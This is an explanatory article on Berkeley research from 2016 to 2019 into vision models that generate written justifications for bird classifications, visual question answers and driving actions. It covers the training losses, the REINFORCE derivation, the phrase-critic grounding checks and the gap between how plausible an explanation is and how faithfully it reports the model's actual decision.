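# Natural-Language Explanations of Vision Models: Berkeley Research, 2016 to 2019

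## Background: image classifiers, caption generators and two kinds of explanation

Between 2016 and 2019, computer vision researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several partner institutions built systems that give written reasons for a neural network's output. One system names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence about the bird's markings. Another answers questions about pictures and gives a reason for each answer. A third, for driving, explains changes of speed or course with clauses such as "because the light has turned green".

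A neural network's behaviour depends on large numbers of numerical weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. No programmer writes the rule that separates a grebe from an albatross, so there is no rule to show a user who asks for one. A sentence in ordinary English, offered in place of the rule, can give a good reason for a decision without giving the actual reason for it. The Berkeley researchers handled this problem differently from paper to paper.

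Their systems share a basic design in which one network makes the decision and another, the explanation generator, writes the sentence. The network that makes the decision is a classifier or, in the car, a controller.

### From pixels to a class

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The Berkeley systems used convolutional networks. The first layer slides small filters, each a patch of weights, across the image and computes how closely each spot matches each filter's pattern, a number called the filter's activation at that spot. Later layers apply their own filters to the activations from earlier layers. Early filters tend to pick out edges and patches of colour, while later ones tend to pick out larger patterns such as eyes or wings.

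By the layer before the last, the network has condensed the photograph into a list of numbers, the penultimate-layer features. In the bird classifier that Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, took as their starting point, the list is 8,192 numbers long. The final layer of a typical classifier multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results, which gives every class a score *s*. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

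p(class c) = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)]

where K is the number of classes, 200 in the case of the birds.

The bird system's explanation generator takes the classifier's penultimate-layer features and predicted class as input. It does not receive the final layer's weights, which determine how much each feature counts towards each species. The generator therefore uses the same evidence as the classifier but may weigh it differently.

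### From features to a sentence

The generators came out of research on image captioning. At their core is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, that summarises the sequence so far. To produce a caption, the LSTM begins with the image features and a marker for the start of a sentence. It outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program draws a word according to those probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats the step until a marker for the end of the sentence comes up. After "this is a black bird with a red", most of the probability might fall on "eye", some on "nape" and next to none on "bicycle". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

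p(sentence | image) = p(w₁ | image) × p(w₂ | w₁, image) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image) × …

Hendricks and colleagues stacked two LSTMs. The lower one takes in the previous word. The upper one combines the lower one's output with the image features and the predicted class to produce probabilities for the next word.

Training requires images that people have already described. At each position in a human sentence, the network receives the words written so far, and training adjusts the weights to make the person's next word more probable. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which rewards the generator for continuing a sentence as a human annotator would and does not take into account how the classifier reached its output.

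### Soft attention

A single list of features for the whole image keeps little record of where anything is. Many captioning and question-answering networks therefore use an earlier layer, which keeps a separate list of features for each region in a grid over the image. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used a 14 by 14 grid, with 2,048 numbers for each of its 196 regions.

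Soft attention reduces such a grid to one list. A small sub-network computes a score for each region, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the network takes the weighted sum of the regions' features:

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_L x_L

Here x_i stands for the features of region i, α_i for its weight, L for the number of regions, and y for the input to the network's next step. If a picture shows a hot dog on a table and the regions covering the hot dog have a combined weight of 0.9, the features of the table make up only a tenth of the mixture. The full set of weights is the attention map, which a researcher can lay over the picture as a heat map to see which regions received the most weight. The attention is "soft" because the network blends all the regions instead of selecting one. The blend changes smoothly as the weights change, so ordinary training can tune the weights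 without anyone marking the right regions by hand.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that only regions inside the attended area of an attention map can have affected the controller's output. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, however, so the exclusion of other regions is a matter of degree. A large weight shows only that a region could have mattered, since later layers may ignore it. Kim and colleagues allow for this and point to earlier work that adds a filtering step to remove regions with no causal effect. They also observe that a map does not connect a particular action with a particular thing in the scene, which is what they wanted a sentence to do. For example, when a map highlights a traffic light, the viewer still has to work out that the car slowed because the light was red.

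### Scores that compare sentences

The Berkeley researchers judged the generated sentences with automatic scores from machine translation and captioning. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated sentence also occur in human reference sentences, with a penalty for sentences that are too short. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms listed in the lexical database WordNet. CIDEr counts shared word sequences but weights those that are rare in the dataset more heavily, so a correct "red eyes" raises the score more than a correct "black wings".

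All of these scores compare a machine's sentence with one or more sentences written by people. The calculation doesn't use the decision-making network, and it uses the image only through what annotators wrote about it. If annotators mention a woodpecker's red crown but the classifier's output depends on the shape of the bill, a generated sentence about the crown will score well and one about the bill will score badly. The scores can therefore indicate an explanation's plausibility, the degree to which it matches what people would say or accept, but not its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what caused the decision.

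Park and colleagues added human judges because automatic scores do not always agree with human preference. This addresses a different weakness, since judges who compare two sentences cannot see into the network either. For the driving system, Kim and colleagues said a real standard of comparison would be a human account of what the controller was "thinking", which they considered impossible to obtain. The improvement they report is therefore a closer match to what human observers wrote about the driving videos.

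### Justification and introspection

The bird paper by Hendricks and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of explanation, and this whole line of work is organised around that distinction. An introspective explanation describes how a model arrived at its output, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications because they thought these might be more useful to people who lack detailed knowledge of computer vision.

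The two example sentences differ in what they describe as well as in vocabulary. The one about filter 2 describes the network, while the one about red eyes describes the bird and can be true even if the eyes had no effect on the classifier's output. Plain words can describe the network too. Any birdwatcher can understand "The classifier's answer depended mainly on the red eye", and an engineer could test it by painting out the eye and running the classifier again. The needs of non-experts are therefore a good reason to use plain language, but a weaker reason to give up claims about the model.

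Hendricks and colleagues took the idea of justification from *Justification Narratives for Individual Classifications*, a 2014 workshop paper by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown. They credit Biran and McKeown with asking why a prediction is justifiable to a user instead of what mechanism produced it. Biran and McKeown set out their approach at greater length in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017). They argue that people without training in machine learning, even experts in the field that the prediction concerns, cannot be expected to follow how a modern model works, however openly someone presents it. Such users need an account of the evidence behind the prediction.

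Biran and McKeown generate explanations from the model's own calculations. Their method applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a learned coefficient and add up the products. A feature's effect on one prediction is its coefficient times its value in that case. Its importance is the coefficient times the feature's average value among training examples of the predicted class, which is the effect one would normally expect. These two quantities determine the feature's role in the explanation. A feature of high importance is normal evidence if its effect is also high, and missing evidence if its effect is low. A feature of low importance but high effect is exceptional evidence. The method then uses fixed templates to put these roles into words. For a bird classifier, it could generate a sentence saying that a red eye is usually strong evidence for this species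 but contributed little here.

For a neural network, Biran and McKeown suggest first fitting a simple linear model that imitates the network's behaviour around the case in question, so the justification would still be based on an estimate of what drove the prediction. In the bird system, a generator trained on human descriptions chooses which evidence to mention, and its choice is not based on any measurement of the classifier. "Justification" therefore means something stronger in Biran and McKeown's work than in the Berkeley papers that borrowed the word.

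The problem predates modern machine learning. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised physicians on infections, reasoned with explicit if-then rules. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of that project, its developer Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule currently in use, to help with debugging. The team then realised that the same rule, translated into English, would give a physician a partial justification for the question the program had just asked. The display was necessarily accurate because it reproduced the rule that was running.

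Rule-based systems' explanations were still only partial. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout pointed out that a translated trace can tell the user what a program did but usually not why doing so was reasonable, because the programmer knows the reasons when writing the program but does not put them in the code. These systems therefore offered a true record of the process but struggled to justify it. The Berkeley group faced the reverse problem with neural networks, for which they could produce a reasonable-sounding justification but not a readable record of the process.

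### What the authors said they were offering

The authors usually stated which kind of explanation they meant, though their wording was sometimes inconsistent. In the introduction to the bird paper, Hendricks and colleagues say they mean justification. In the conclusion, however, they describe a framework that "provides explanations of a visual classifier", which a casual reader would take for a claim about how the classifier works. They also predict that future models will look "deeper" into networks and "perhaps begin to explain the internal mechanism of deep models".

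Park and colleagues call their system's output a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", meaning that it explains a decision after it has been made, and compare it to one person explaining another's actions. They concede that a justification may not help an engineer debug a system, but argue that justification is an AI problem in its own right, because one can ask why anyone would say a picture shows a calico cat as well as whether it does. This defence is fair when the user has the picture and wants help checking the answer, but weaker when the user wants to know how the network will behave on the next picture.

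The most explicit disclaimer is in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which presents a system that produces sentences about why a bird does not belong to some other species. The paper says the generated text "is not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural ...", but its abstract opens by recommending natural language as a way for an AI agent "to articulate a reasoning process".

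Only Kim and colleagues, in the 2018 driving paper, claim to produce introspective explanations. They use "rationalization" for an after-the-fact justification and "introspective" for explanations based on the system's internal state, which "represent causal relationships between the system's input and its behavior". They say a self-driving car should explain itself to win its users' acceptance, to let them anticipate what it will do, and to help them and the vehicle communicate preferences. They argue that rationalizations can help with acceptance but do less for the other two aims.

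That argument is in tension with the one in the bird paper, because a passenger is also a non-expert, and here the needs of non-experts count in favour of introspection. To support their claim, Kim and colleagues align the explanation generator's attention map with the controller's, so that both draw on the same parts of the scene. The wording still comes from human annotators who watched recordings of people driving, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reference explanations are often rationalizations themselves.

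### People, papers and funding

Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata co-wrote all five of the papers from 2016 to 2018 listed below. Darrell led the work at Berkeley. Akata was at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, at the time of the first bird paper and had moved to the University of Amsterdam by 2018. Lisa Anne Hendricks, at Berkeley, was first author of the papers on birds, and Ronghang Hu, also at Berkeley, joined her on two of them. Dong Huk Park led the work on visual questions. Its last author was Marcus Rohrbach, who had by then moved from Berkeley to Facebook AI Research. Jinkyu Kim led the driving papers with John Canny. Anna Rohrbach, who held posts at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute, worked on both visual questions and driving.

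- 2016: *Generating Visual Explanations*, by Hendricks and colleagues, on reasons for naming a bird's species.
- 2017: *Grounding Visual Explanations*, by Hendricks, Hu, Darrell and Akata, on checking whether the phrases in an explanation match the image.
- 2018: *Multimodal Explanations*, by Park and colleagues, on reasons for answers to visual questions and for labels of human activities, with a map that points to the evidence.
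- 2018: *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, by Hendricks and colleagues, on why a bird is not of another species.
- 2018: *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, by Kim and colleagues, on reasons for a car's acceleration and changes of course.
- 2019: a paper by Kim, Canny and colleagues in which advice in words feeds into the driving controller.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for part of the work. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, write that the agency planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The bird paper predates the programme's start and acknowledges funding from DARPA and several other funders. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published on 10 August 2016, cites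 the paper as a promising direction, in which one might train a second network to generate explanations without identifying what the original network's features mean. The agency classed this as "deep explanation", alongside techniques that do try to label a network's internal parts.

At a briefing for applicants the next day, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), presented *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which gave a planning figure of about $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team. The agency planned to measure success by having users rate how clear and useful an explanation was, and by testing whether they could predict what the system would do and whether they performed their own tasks better. A persuasive sentence with no connection to the network could get good ratings, but it would be less likely to help users predict the system's mistakes.

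Eleven development teams started work in DARPA's explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning's progress briefing that November, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), lists Darrell as the Berkeley team's principal investigator. The team also included Akata, Canny and partners at Boston University and the imaging company Kitware. One slide shows a bird explanation in the style of the 2016 work, about a downy woodpecker with a red spot on its crown. Park and colleagues acknowledge partial support from the programme. Gunning and Aha's later account of the teams' progress, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, lists both post hoc and introspective explanations among Berkeley's aims and cites the work of Park's group as the example of the post hoc kind.

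## Sentences that fit both the class and the image: the bird explanations of 2016

Bird species are a demanding test for explanations because many of them look alike. A caption that correctly describes a black bird with a pointed bill may still fit several species, so it is a poor reason for choosing one of them. In the 2016 bird paper, Hendricks and colleagues therefore required explanations to name features that set the predicted species apart from others (class relevance) and to be true of the particular photograph (image relevance).

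### Description, definition and explanation

The paper introduces these requirements by comparing three kinds of sentence about a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. A description depends only on the photograph. For a grebe on the water, it might accurately mention a large bird with a white neck and a black back. The same words also fit an albatross on the water, and the paper's example uses one description for both.

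A definition depends only on the class, so every photograph of a species gets the same sentence. The example definition of the Laysan albatross lists a hooked yellow beak, a black back and a white belly. These features help to tell the species apart, but the belly may be hidden when the bird is swimming.

An explanation depends on both the photograph and the class. The explanation for the grebe mentions a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye, and the red eye helps to rule out the albatross. For an albatross in flight, the explanation mentions the large wingspan, hooked beak and white belly. For a swimming albatross, it mentions the hooked beak again, but describes the neck and back instead of the wings and belly. These sentences seem to be illustrations rather than the system's output, because the trained definition model describes the Laysan albatross differently, with a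 white head and an orange beak.

Class relevance depends on the whole sentence. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of an all-black bird with a bright red eye. That combination suggests a bronzed cowbird, although many birds are black and others have red eyes. This makes training difficult because the usual loss for caption generators scores one word at a time.

Many bird-recognition systems already used lists of attributes, and a list of the attributes present in a photograph could serve as an explanation instead of a sentence. Hendricks and colleagues objected that experts have to annotate the attributes, that someone has to revise the list when new species are added, and that laypeople may not understand entries such as "spatulate bill shape".

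### Training sentences that give no reasons

The photographs came from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. For *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) had collected five sentences for each image, nearly 59,000 in all. They wanted text that would help a computer recognise species, and asked people to describe the birds. Hendricks (2019) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Visual Understanding through Natural Language*, that the writers were not bird experts.

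Nobody had asked these writers why a bird belonged to its species, but some mentioned a distinguishing feature anyway. One described a red-winged blackbird as mostly black with a small red and yellow portion in its wing. Others left such features out, such as the bronzed cowbird's red eyes. The system had to learn which features matter from how words and species occur together across the dataset, which makes the method easy to apply elsewhere. XAITK, a toolkit for explainable AI, lists any fine-grained dataset with descriptions as suitable in its entry for the method, *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*.

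The word "because" comes from a fixed template, not from the training sentences. The program prints an opening such as "This is a Kentucky Warbler because" and adds the generated text after it. The explanation generator learns to write only the second half, a description that the template turns into a reason.

### The two inputs

The generator's 8,192 image features come from a compact bilinear classifier, which combines the activations of pairs of filters to record which visual patterns occur together. Storing every pair would take a lot of memory, so the network uses a compressed estimate of the full set. The classifier identifies the correct species in 84% of images.

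The other input is a vector that stands for the predicted class. To make it, Hendricks and colleagues trained an ordinary caption generator on the bird photographs, then averaged the hidden state of its LSTM over the sentences for each species. The resulting vector summarizes how people write about that species.

Hendricks and colleagues wanted the class vector to help with details that are hard to make out. Suppose a photograph shows a small red mark near a bird's eye. If people usually mention a red eye when they describe this species, the vector makes "eye" more probable than "eyebrow". This will often improve the sentence, but it also lets the generator fill a gap in the visual evidence with whatever is typical of the species.

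### The relevance loss

Two terms make up the training objective. The first, the relevance loss, is the word-by-word cross-entropy loss of ordinary captioning:

L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

Here, I is the image, C is its class, w₀ to wₜ are the words of the human sentence up to the current point, and N is the number of examples in a training batch. With natural logarithms, a human word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it 0.05. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, and training to minimise it as printed would make the human sentences less probable.

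This loss favours phrases that people use often. "Black bird with a pointy beak" is a good guess for many photographs of black birds, so a generator can do fairly well by repeating it. The loss has no term that measures whether the finished sentence distinguishes a cowbird from a raven.

### A reward for identifying the species

The second term, the discriminative loss, scores whole sentences. During training the generator produces a sentence, and a separate network, the sentence classifier, tries to name the species from the words alone. The reward is the probability that it gives to the correct species:

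R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

where w̃ is the generated sentence. The full objective, which training minimises, is

L_R − λ E[R_D(w̃)]

where E stands for the average over all the sentences that the generator might produce for this image and class, each weighted by its probability, and λ sets how much the reward counts against the relevance loss.

Hendricks and colleagues trained the sentence classifier, a single-layer LSTM, on the human descriptions and then froze its weights. It identified the right species for 22% of human sentences it had not been trained on. Random guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so the sentences carry information about species, though often not much. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that many descriptions lack distinguishing details. "This is a white bird with grey wings", for example, fits several species. They considered adding text from field guides,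 but that would have required matching the guides' vocabulary to the annotators'.

The sentence classifier receives only the sentence, not the photograph, so anything that helps to identify the species has to be in the words. Hendricks and colleagues call the sentence an "information bottleneck". Later methods for describing a network's internals use a similar check, in which a second network has to recover something from the text alone. In the bird system, however, a sentence about a red eye earns the same reward whether or not the eye is visible, and only the relevance loss discourages it when the eye is hidden. Neither the reward nor the loss depends on which features led the image classifier to its answer.

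### Training through sampled words

Ordinary training calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. This calculation fails when the program draws words at random. A small change in the weights might raise the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the drawn word is still either "red" or something else. Because the reward depends on the drawn words, it has no usable gradient with respect to the weights for any one sentence.

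The average reward over all possible sentences changes smoothly, because every sentence's probability does. But there are far too many sentences to add up. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word sequences.

Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The average reward is the sum of p(w̃) R_D(w̃) over all sentences, and only the probabilities depend on the generator's weights. Its gradient is therefore the sum of R_D(w̃) ∇p(w̃), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to those weights. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇p(w̃) equals p(w̃) ∇log p(w̃), which gives

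∇E[R_D(w̃)] = E[R_D(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)]

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own sentences, so the program can estimate it by drawing a sentence and computing the quantity inside the brackets. The gradient for a training step becomes

∇L_R − λ R_D(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)

In effect, the program makes each sampled sentence more probable in proportion to its reward.

As an invented example of how the average reward is calculated, suppose that for a photograph of a bronzed cowbird the generator can write only A, "a black bird with a red eye", or B, "a black bird with a short bill". It writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The sentence classifier gives the correct species a probability of 0.6 after A and 0.1 after B, so the average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

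If a single weight, θ, controls the choice, with p(A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), then raising θ makes A more likely. The slope of log p(A) with respect to θ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the slope of log p(B) is −0.2. If the program draws A, its estimate of the gradient is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, a large step towards A. If it draws B, the estimate is 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, a small step towards B. Weighted by how often the program draws each sentence, the average estimate is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × (−0.02) = 0.08, which is exactly the slope of the average reward. Raising θ by 0.08 increases the probability of the red-eye sentence from 0.20 to about 0.21. Over many such steps, the generator becomes more likely to produce sentences from which the sentence classifier can identify the species.

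### Five models compared

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions. The description model receives only the image features, and the definition model receives only the class. The explanation-label model receives both but trains without the reward. The explanation-discriminative model trains with the reward but does not receive the class.

The researchers measured image relevance with METEOR and CIDEr, using the human sentences for the same photograph as references. For class relevance, they first computed a class similarity score, which is CIDEr with all the human sentences about the species as references. A model could raise this score by writing better English, so they also ranked the 200 species by how closely their human sentences matched each generated sentence, and recorded the rank of the correct species. A class rank of 1 means that the sentence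 resembled descriptions of its own species more than those of any other. These scores are for images that the classifier labelled correctly, but the researchers report the same trends across all images.

| Model | Image | Class | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (1–200, lower is better) | Birdwatchers' rank (1–5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
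| Definition | no | yes | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | yes | yes | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | yes | no | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Explanation | yes | yes | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on every measure. Its CIDEr score was 56.7, against 42.0 for the description model, and its mean class rank was 13.12, against 24.43. The reward produced much of the CIDEr gain, adding 9.9 points to the description model and 12.0 to the explanation-label model. METEOR rose much less. One likely reason is that the rare phrases CIDEr weights heavily also help the sentence classifier.

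The image relevance scores are hard to interpret because the definition model, which has no access to the photograph, slightly outscored the description model, which does. Hendricks and colleagues take this as a sign that category information helps in describing birds. It also means that a sentence can score well by naming features typical of the species, since annotators tend to mention these.

They also ran the definition model with the reward, and it reached a CIDEr score of 51.7, a class similarity of 48.8 and a class rank of 15.5. A system with no access to the image therefore closed about two-thirds of the CIDEr gap between the description model and the full system. The photograph's contribution is easier to see in the remaining five points, from 51.7 to the full system's 56.7.

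The sentence classifier can also be used to measure how well the generated sentences identify a species. It named the right species from 59.13% of the full system's sentences and 22.32% of the description model's. Hendricks and colleagues call this an unfair test, because some of the models were trained to write sentences that the same classifier would label correctly. The 59.13% is also far above the classifier's 22% accuracy on unseen human sentences. The generator may have learned to include more distinguishing features than people do, or it may have learned which wordings this classifier responds to.

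In her thesis, Hendricks reports different accuracies for the same comparison, 54.38% and 14.74%. She also adds a test with a classifier that was not used to train the generator, and in that test the full system's lead shrank to two points, 65.6% against 63.6%. That classifier also received features from the parts of the photograph that the phrases referred to, so the wording may have mattered less.

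### Judgments by people

Two experienced birdwatchers ranked the five models' sentences for 91 randomly chosen images by how well each explained the species label. The full system had the best mean rank, 2.78. The definition model came second with 2.92 and the description model fourth with 3.11. Hendricks and colleagues wrongly named the description model as the runner-up in the text of their March 2016 preprint. They named the definition model in the published version, though the figures in the table are the same in both.

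The differences are small. Five models ranked at random would each average a rank of 3, so the full system did better than chance by 0.22 of a place. The researchers do not report how closely the two judges agreed. Both judges were friends of Hendricks, according to the acknowledgements in her thesis, so the test was less independent than one with strangers.

The rankings suggest that the class input mattered to birdwatchers. All three models that received the class had a mean rank below 3, and both models without it were above 3. The birdwatchers ranked the explanation-discriminative model last, although it had the second-highest CIDEr score. When the class was not an input, adding the reward improved the sentences' scores but made the birdwatchers like them slightly less.

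In another test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a generated sentence and chose which of two photographs of similar species it referred to. Hendricks and colleagues used 200 images, one for each species, with five workers for each, and counted an image as correctly chosen if at least four workers picked it. The workers met this standard for 56% of the images with sentences from the full system and for 52% with sentences from the description model. The difference is eight images, too few to show much. Random guessing would meet the standard about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence were informative.

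### How far the sentences follow the photograph

The published examples show more clearly what each input contributes. For one bronzed cowbird, the description model mentions a nearly all-black bird with a short pointy bill, and the full system adds the red eye. For a white-necked raven, the full system mentions the white nape. The full system's sentences can also differ between photographs of the same species. It mentions a red spot on the crown of one downy woodpecker and a black and white striped head on another, where no red spot is visible. The definition model mentions the red spot for both birds.

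The explanation-label model sometimes made no apparent use of the photograph. In three of the seven examples that compare all five models, its sentence is identical to the definition model's. The full system produced different sentences in those three examples. The reward may have made it rely more on the image, or it may have learned a different stock sentence for each species. Sentences from the version of the definition model trained with the reward would help settle this, but the paper gives only that version's scores.

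The preprint by Hendricks and colleagues includes a more direct test, which they left out of the published paper. They used photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and ran the generator on each one three times, once with the correct class label and once with each of the other two. The table lists the features the generator mentioned.

| Photograph | Label: Baltimore oriole | Label: cliff swallow | Label: painted bunting |
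|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore oriole | black head, orange body, black wings and tail | black crown, black throat, white belly | red belly, green head, yellow throat |
| Cliff swallow | black head, small beak | black crown, brown wing, white breast | red belly, blue head |
| Painted bunting | orange body, black head, small orange beak | black body, red throat, white belly | red belly, green head, yellow throat |

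When given the label "painted bunting", the generator described the swallow as having a red belly and a blue head, and the oriole as having a green head. None of these colours was in the photographs. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that some labels carry strong class information that heavily influences the sentence. They take the red and yellow in the oriole's sentence, which are close to the bird's real yellow-orange, as a sign that the image also matters.

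That second conclusion is doubtful, because the generator produced the same sentence, "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat", for the real painted bunting. The label alone could account for the red and yellow. Other entries in the table give better evidence that the image has an effect. With the label "Baltimore oriole", the generator mentioned orange for the oriole and the bunting but not for the swallow. With the label "painted bunting", it wrote a different sentence for the swallow than for the other two birds. The photograph therefore changed the sentence in some cases, but the label still introduced features that were not in the photograph.

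Three photographs cannot show how often this happens, and painted buntings are unusually colourful. Still, the test changed the label and kept the image fixed, so it shows that the label affected the wording. The generator needed only the name of a species to produce supporting evidence for it. The test does not show why the classifier chose a label. In her thesis, Hendricks describes the explanations as post hoc because the explanation mechanism had no effect on the classification.

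A similar mismatch occurs in normal use when the classifier makes a mistake and the generator receives the wrong label. The published paper by Hendricks and colleagues includes examples of this instead of the label-swapping test. In one, the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the generator described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. The definition model's sentence for the cactus wren also includes a long thin beak, a brown body and spotted feathers. In another, the classifier mistook a great crested flycatcher for a gray kingbird, and the generator described a grey bird with a white throat.

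Hendricks and colleagues observe that explanations of wrong predictions usually fit the image and mention features the pictured bird shares with the predicted species. A user who knows albatrosses might spot the error from the sentence about the wren. To a user who doesn't, the sentence makes the wrong answer seem better supported. In her thesis, Hendricks says it is unclear what an explanation for an incorrect decision should do.

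An explanation can also contain false details when the label is correct. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that class relevance and image relevance often conflict, since a model can learn to mention a species' usual features "without even looking at the image". They added a phrase-critic, a network that scores how well the phrases in each candidate sentence match the photograph, so that the system could choose a sentence the image better supports.

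## Checking that the stated evidence is in the image, and explaining why not another class

Hendricks and colleagues worried that people would stop trusting a system if it cited distinguishing features they could not see in the image. To address this, *Grounding Visual Explanations* leaves the 2016 generator unchanged and selects among its sentences.

### The phrase-critic

The program first samples 100 sentences from the generator. A rule-based tool then labels each word's part of speech and extracts the attribute phrases. These are either a noun with a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled") or one or more adjectives before a noun ("red and orange head").

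Next, a grounding model from earlier work by Hu and others searches the photograph for each phrase. It proposes boxes, compares the phrase with the visual features inside each, and returns the best box with a matching score. The model was trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with descriptions of marked regions, but never on marked bird parts.

These matching scores are not comparable across body parts, so simply averaging them would be an unreliable way to rank sentences. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correctly located "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic learns to correct for this. An LSTM encodes each phrase together with the features of its box and its matching score, and a two-layer network turns the result into one relevance score, S, for the whole sentence.

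To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues paired true sentences with false ones and minimised a ranking loss:

L_rank = max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

If the true sentence scores 2.3 and the false one 1.8, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the true sentence scores at least one point higher, so the critic learns only from pairs it does not yet separate by that margin.

False sentences were harder to find than true ones. A human description of another bird is often either so different that the critic learns little from rejecting it, or so similar that it also fits the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues therefore made ten false sentences for each image by changing attributes in a true one. For example, "red head" might become "black head", assuming that a head cannot be both. They also swapped body parts, turning "yellow belly" into "yellow beak", but a bird can have both, so some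 of these supposedly false sentences may have been true.

The critic scores a sentence's truth but not its grammar, so it would give a high score to "a bird with a long neck, long neck, and red beak" if both features were present. The program therefore discards any sentence whose log probability under the generator is below −5, and picks the remaining sentence with the highest relevance score. With natural logarithms, the cut-off is a probability of about 0.7%, which at most 148 sentences can reach for one photograph. The rule therefore favours the generator's most common phrasings, and a sentence about an unusual but visible marking may be discarded. The critic also cannot add a detail that none of the 100 candidates mentions.

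### Truer sentences, by how much

Hendricks and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 test images and asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each phrase in the chosen sentence was visible. Three workers judged each image, and a phrase counted as correct if two of them agreed. One comparison system chose the most fluent of the 100 sentences, and another chose the sentence with the highest average matching score from the grounding model.

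| Method of choosing the sentence | Correct phrases | Sentences with every phrase correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency alone | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| Average grounding score | 76.32% | 49.85% |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for whole sentences, 59.67% for the critic and 51.49% for fluency alone. By either set of figures, about four in ten of the critic's sentences still mentioned something the workers could not see.

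In the table, the share of fully correct sentences rises by almost ten points, while the share of correct phrases rises only from 76.64% to 77.96%. If every sentence had two phrases and errors fell at random, that rise in correct phrases would add only about two points to the share of fully correct sentences. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the critic did better on sentences because it had trained on whole sentences. The errors may have been concentrated in fewer sentences, or the critic may have picked sentences with fewer phrases and so fewer chances of a mistake. The paper doesn't give the phrase counts needed to distinguish these possibilities.

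The workers also did not judge whether the sentences still distinguished the species from others. Ranking sentences by truth alone could favour safe ones such as "this is a black bird", and the only evidence against this is a set of selected examples. In one, the sentence chosen by the critic for a red-faced cormorant mentions the long neck and red cheek patch, while the sentence with the best average grounding score mentions a white eye that the bird does not have. In a failure case, a bird with a black beak holds a red fruit, and the chosen sentence says its beak is red.

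The boxes also let a reader see which part of the image each phrase refers to. Workers found explanations with boxes more informative in 41.9% of cases and equally informative in 49.3%. But the boxes show where the grounding model found a match for the phrase, not where the classifier found its evidence.

Hendricks and colleagues also tried the critic on FOIL, a dataset of captions for everyday photographs in which each false caption has exactly one wrong word. The critic told true captions from false ones with 87.00% accuracy, against 64.14% for the best earlier system. To find the wrong word, the program removed each word in turn and chose the one whose removal raised the score most. This method was right 73.72% of the time, while the best competing figure was 39.80%. The program then tried replacement words and found the correct one 49.60% of the time, against a best competing figure of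 22.16%. The critic did much better here than on birds, perhaps because a boat in place of a train is easier to detect than a wrong eye colour.

### Unsupported words in ordinary captions

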